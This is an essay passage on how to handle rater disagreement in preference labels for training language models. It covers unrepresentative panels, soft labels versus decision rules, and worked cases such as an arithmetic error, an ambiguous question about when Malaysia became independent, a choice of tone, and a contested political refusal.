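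Perspectivists can reply that their view never required accepting every label. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, raters can reasonably label a painting of a bird as "bird" or "painting" but not as "cat". Fleisig and colleagues also recommend deciding for each task how much to rely on experts and how much on everyone's views. They count lived experience as expertise, because members of an affected community may notice a harm that others miss. This is a good reply, but it requires someone to set limits on acceptable disagreement before counting the labels. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that most research leaves these limits unstated, even for terms as disputed as "toxicity".

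A second objection is that the raters may not represent any particular population. American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for example, are disproportionately young and white, and a few very active workers can supply most of a dataset's labels. Suppose 80 per cent of a panel comes from a group in which 70 per cent prefer A, and the rest come from a group in which 20 per cent do. The panel votes 60/40 for A. If the two groups are equally large in the population, only 45 per cent of people prefer A, so a soft label of 0.6 ranks the less popular response first even though it records the panel's votes accurately.

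Returning to majority labels would not help, because they come from the same panel. Fleisig and colleagues suggest recruiting more people from underrepresented groups and limiting how many items each person labels. But a developer can correct only for recorded characteristics, and the ones usually recorded may not be the relevant ones. In one study they cite, gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement about hate speech well. In another, social media use and opinions about toxic content online were much better predictors. More recruitment also means more work for small groups, who may get little in return.

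### From a distribution of opinion to a decision

The remaining objection is that a distribution of opinion does not say what a model should do. Suppose 60 per cent of users like only response A and 40 per cent like only response B. A developer could follow at least three rules:

- Always giving A satisfies 60 per cent of users.
- Giving A and B at random in proportion to the votes satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent, but no group always loses.
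- Giving each user the response they like satisfies everyone, if the developer knows their tastes.

The vote is the same in each case, so it cannot justify choosing one rule over another. There may also be a third response that 80 per cent would accept, and a vote between A and B contains no information about it.

Comparing every pair of responses may not reveal a compromise either. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example in which two populations rank a short, a medium and a long response. In the mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the divided population, half the people rank them short, medium, long and the other half rank them long, medium, short. Every pairwise vote is 50/50 in both populations. But everyone in the divided population ranks the medium response second,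 while a third of the mixed population ranks it last.

Asking people for their favourite of the three responses would distinguish the populations. Each response would get a third of the votes in the mixed population, but the medium response would get none in the divided one. A developer who relied only on these votes might discard the medium response, even though it could be the best compromise. Asking people which responses they find acceptable would show whether it is.

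Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivism still requires a decision. They argue that majority voting also involves deciding whose views count, which developers often do without noticing. If developers state that decision openly, other people can challenge it. Personalisation requires a decision too, because matching a scientific explanation to a student's level is useful, but supporting misinformation that a user already believes is not.

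Sometimes a better response makes the choice unnecessary. If one rater prefers A because it avoids discrimination and another prefers B because it is concise, a response with both qualities may satisfy both.

When a choice remains, Coyne advises looking at the standard the question appeals to. If the standard is independent of anyone's opinion, raters should give evidence about it. If a community's values make up the standard, as with offensiveness, the developer needs evidence about those values. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no such standard settles the matter, either the designers or representatives of the public have to decide. The following cases apply this advice to four pairs of responses, each with a 60/40 vote for A.

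### An arithmetic error

A user asks for 17 × 24. Response A explains its method clearly but gives 398, while response B gives 408 without explanation. The correct answer is 340 + 68 = 408, so the developer should mark B as preferred, however many raters chose A. If some of the 60 per cent who chose A noticed the error but valued the explanation more, the instructions should state that correctness comes first. The developer could also add a third response that explains the method and gives 408.

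The original votes are still worth keeping in a separate file. A study of how often people choose a wrong answer because it is well explained would report the 60 per cent as its result, and that figure would be lost if corrected labels replaced the votes.

### An ambiguous request

A user asks when Malaysia became independent. Response A says 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and response B says 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua and colleagues use this question to show how keeping a single winner can hide a valid answer. Two raters may agree about what happened in both years and still choose different responses, because they take "Malaysia" to mean different things. Cohnitz and Marques call such disputes "merely verbal" in *Disagreements*.

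The developer should leave the original pair out of training and write a response that gives both dates and explains them. The developer can then ask raters who chose A and raters who chose B whether they accept it. If both groups do, the developer can train the model to prefer it to either original. This works because the two answers fit in one sentence. When the possible meanings of a request lead to entirely different tasks, as with the request to act as a database server, the model should ask the user which one they meant.

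### A matter of style

Responses A and B have the same content, but A has a neutral tone and B an excited one. The developer should first let raters record a tie, to check that they care about the difference. If they do, Coyne would let the designers choose the tone, because there is no correct answer and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. The designers may want evidence about what customers like, but they have no moral duty to follow it.

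The developer can reasonably make the neutral tone the default and let users change it. The 40 per cent of raters who preferred the other tone are evidence of demand for it, and the developer should not mark them down for poor work. A specific request can give a question of style a right answer. If the user has asked for a letter of condolence, an excited tone fails the task, and the developer can correct a label that favours it.

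### A contested refusal

Suppose a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election. Response A names the winner, and response B declines to discuss politics. Coyne uses this question as an example of a case for authority. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether a widely used model answers or refuses affects democratic life, so the public should have a say in that choice.

If the public has a say, a majority could vote to hide a fact. The developer can reduce this risk by letting the panel decide only whether the model should answer. Evidence settles what any answer must contain, so no vote can make the model name the wrong winner. Such a panel is still needed if moral realism is true. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that people can disagree about a moral question without fault even if it has a true answer, provided that "fault" refers to how they reached their beliefs. The developer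 would still need a fair way to act while they disagree.

The panel should vote on a rule for all elections instead of on this one pair. Flanigan and Si point out that some priorities, such as equal treatment, apply to a system's behaviour as a whole. A member who cares about equal treatment may accept a refusal here only if the model also refuses to name the winners of other disputed elections, which a single comparison does not show. Members should also be able to report that they are torn, so that the developer does not mistake a reluctant vote for a firm one.

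The developer should recruit the panel to represent the public and choose the voting rule before seeing any votes, so that it can't pick the rule that gives the result it wants. If the panel then decides by 60 to 40 that the model should answer, the developer trains on A and writes the decision into the instructions for ordinary raters. Those raters are now applying the panel's decision, so one who chooses the refusal has misapplied the instructions, even though a panel member could legitimately have voted for it. The developer should correct the label but record the objection for the panel's next review.
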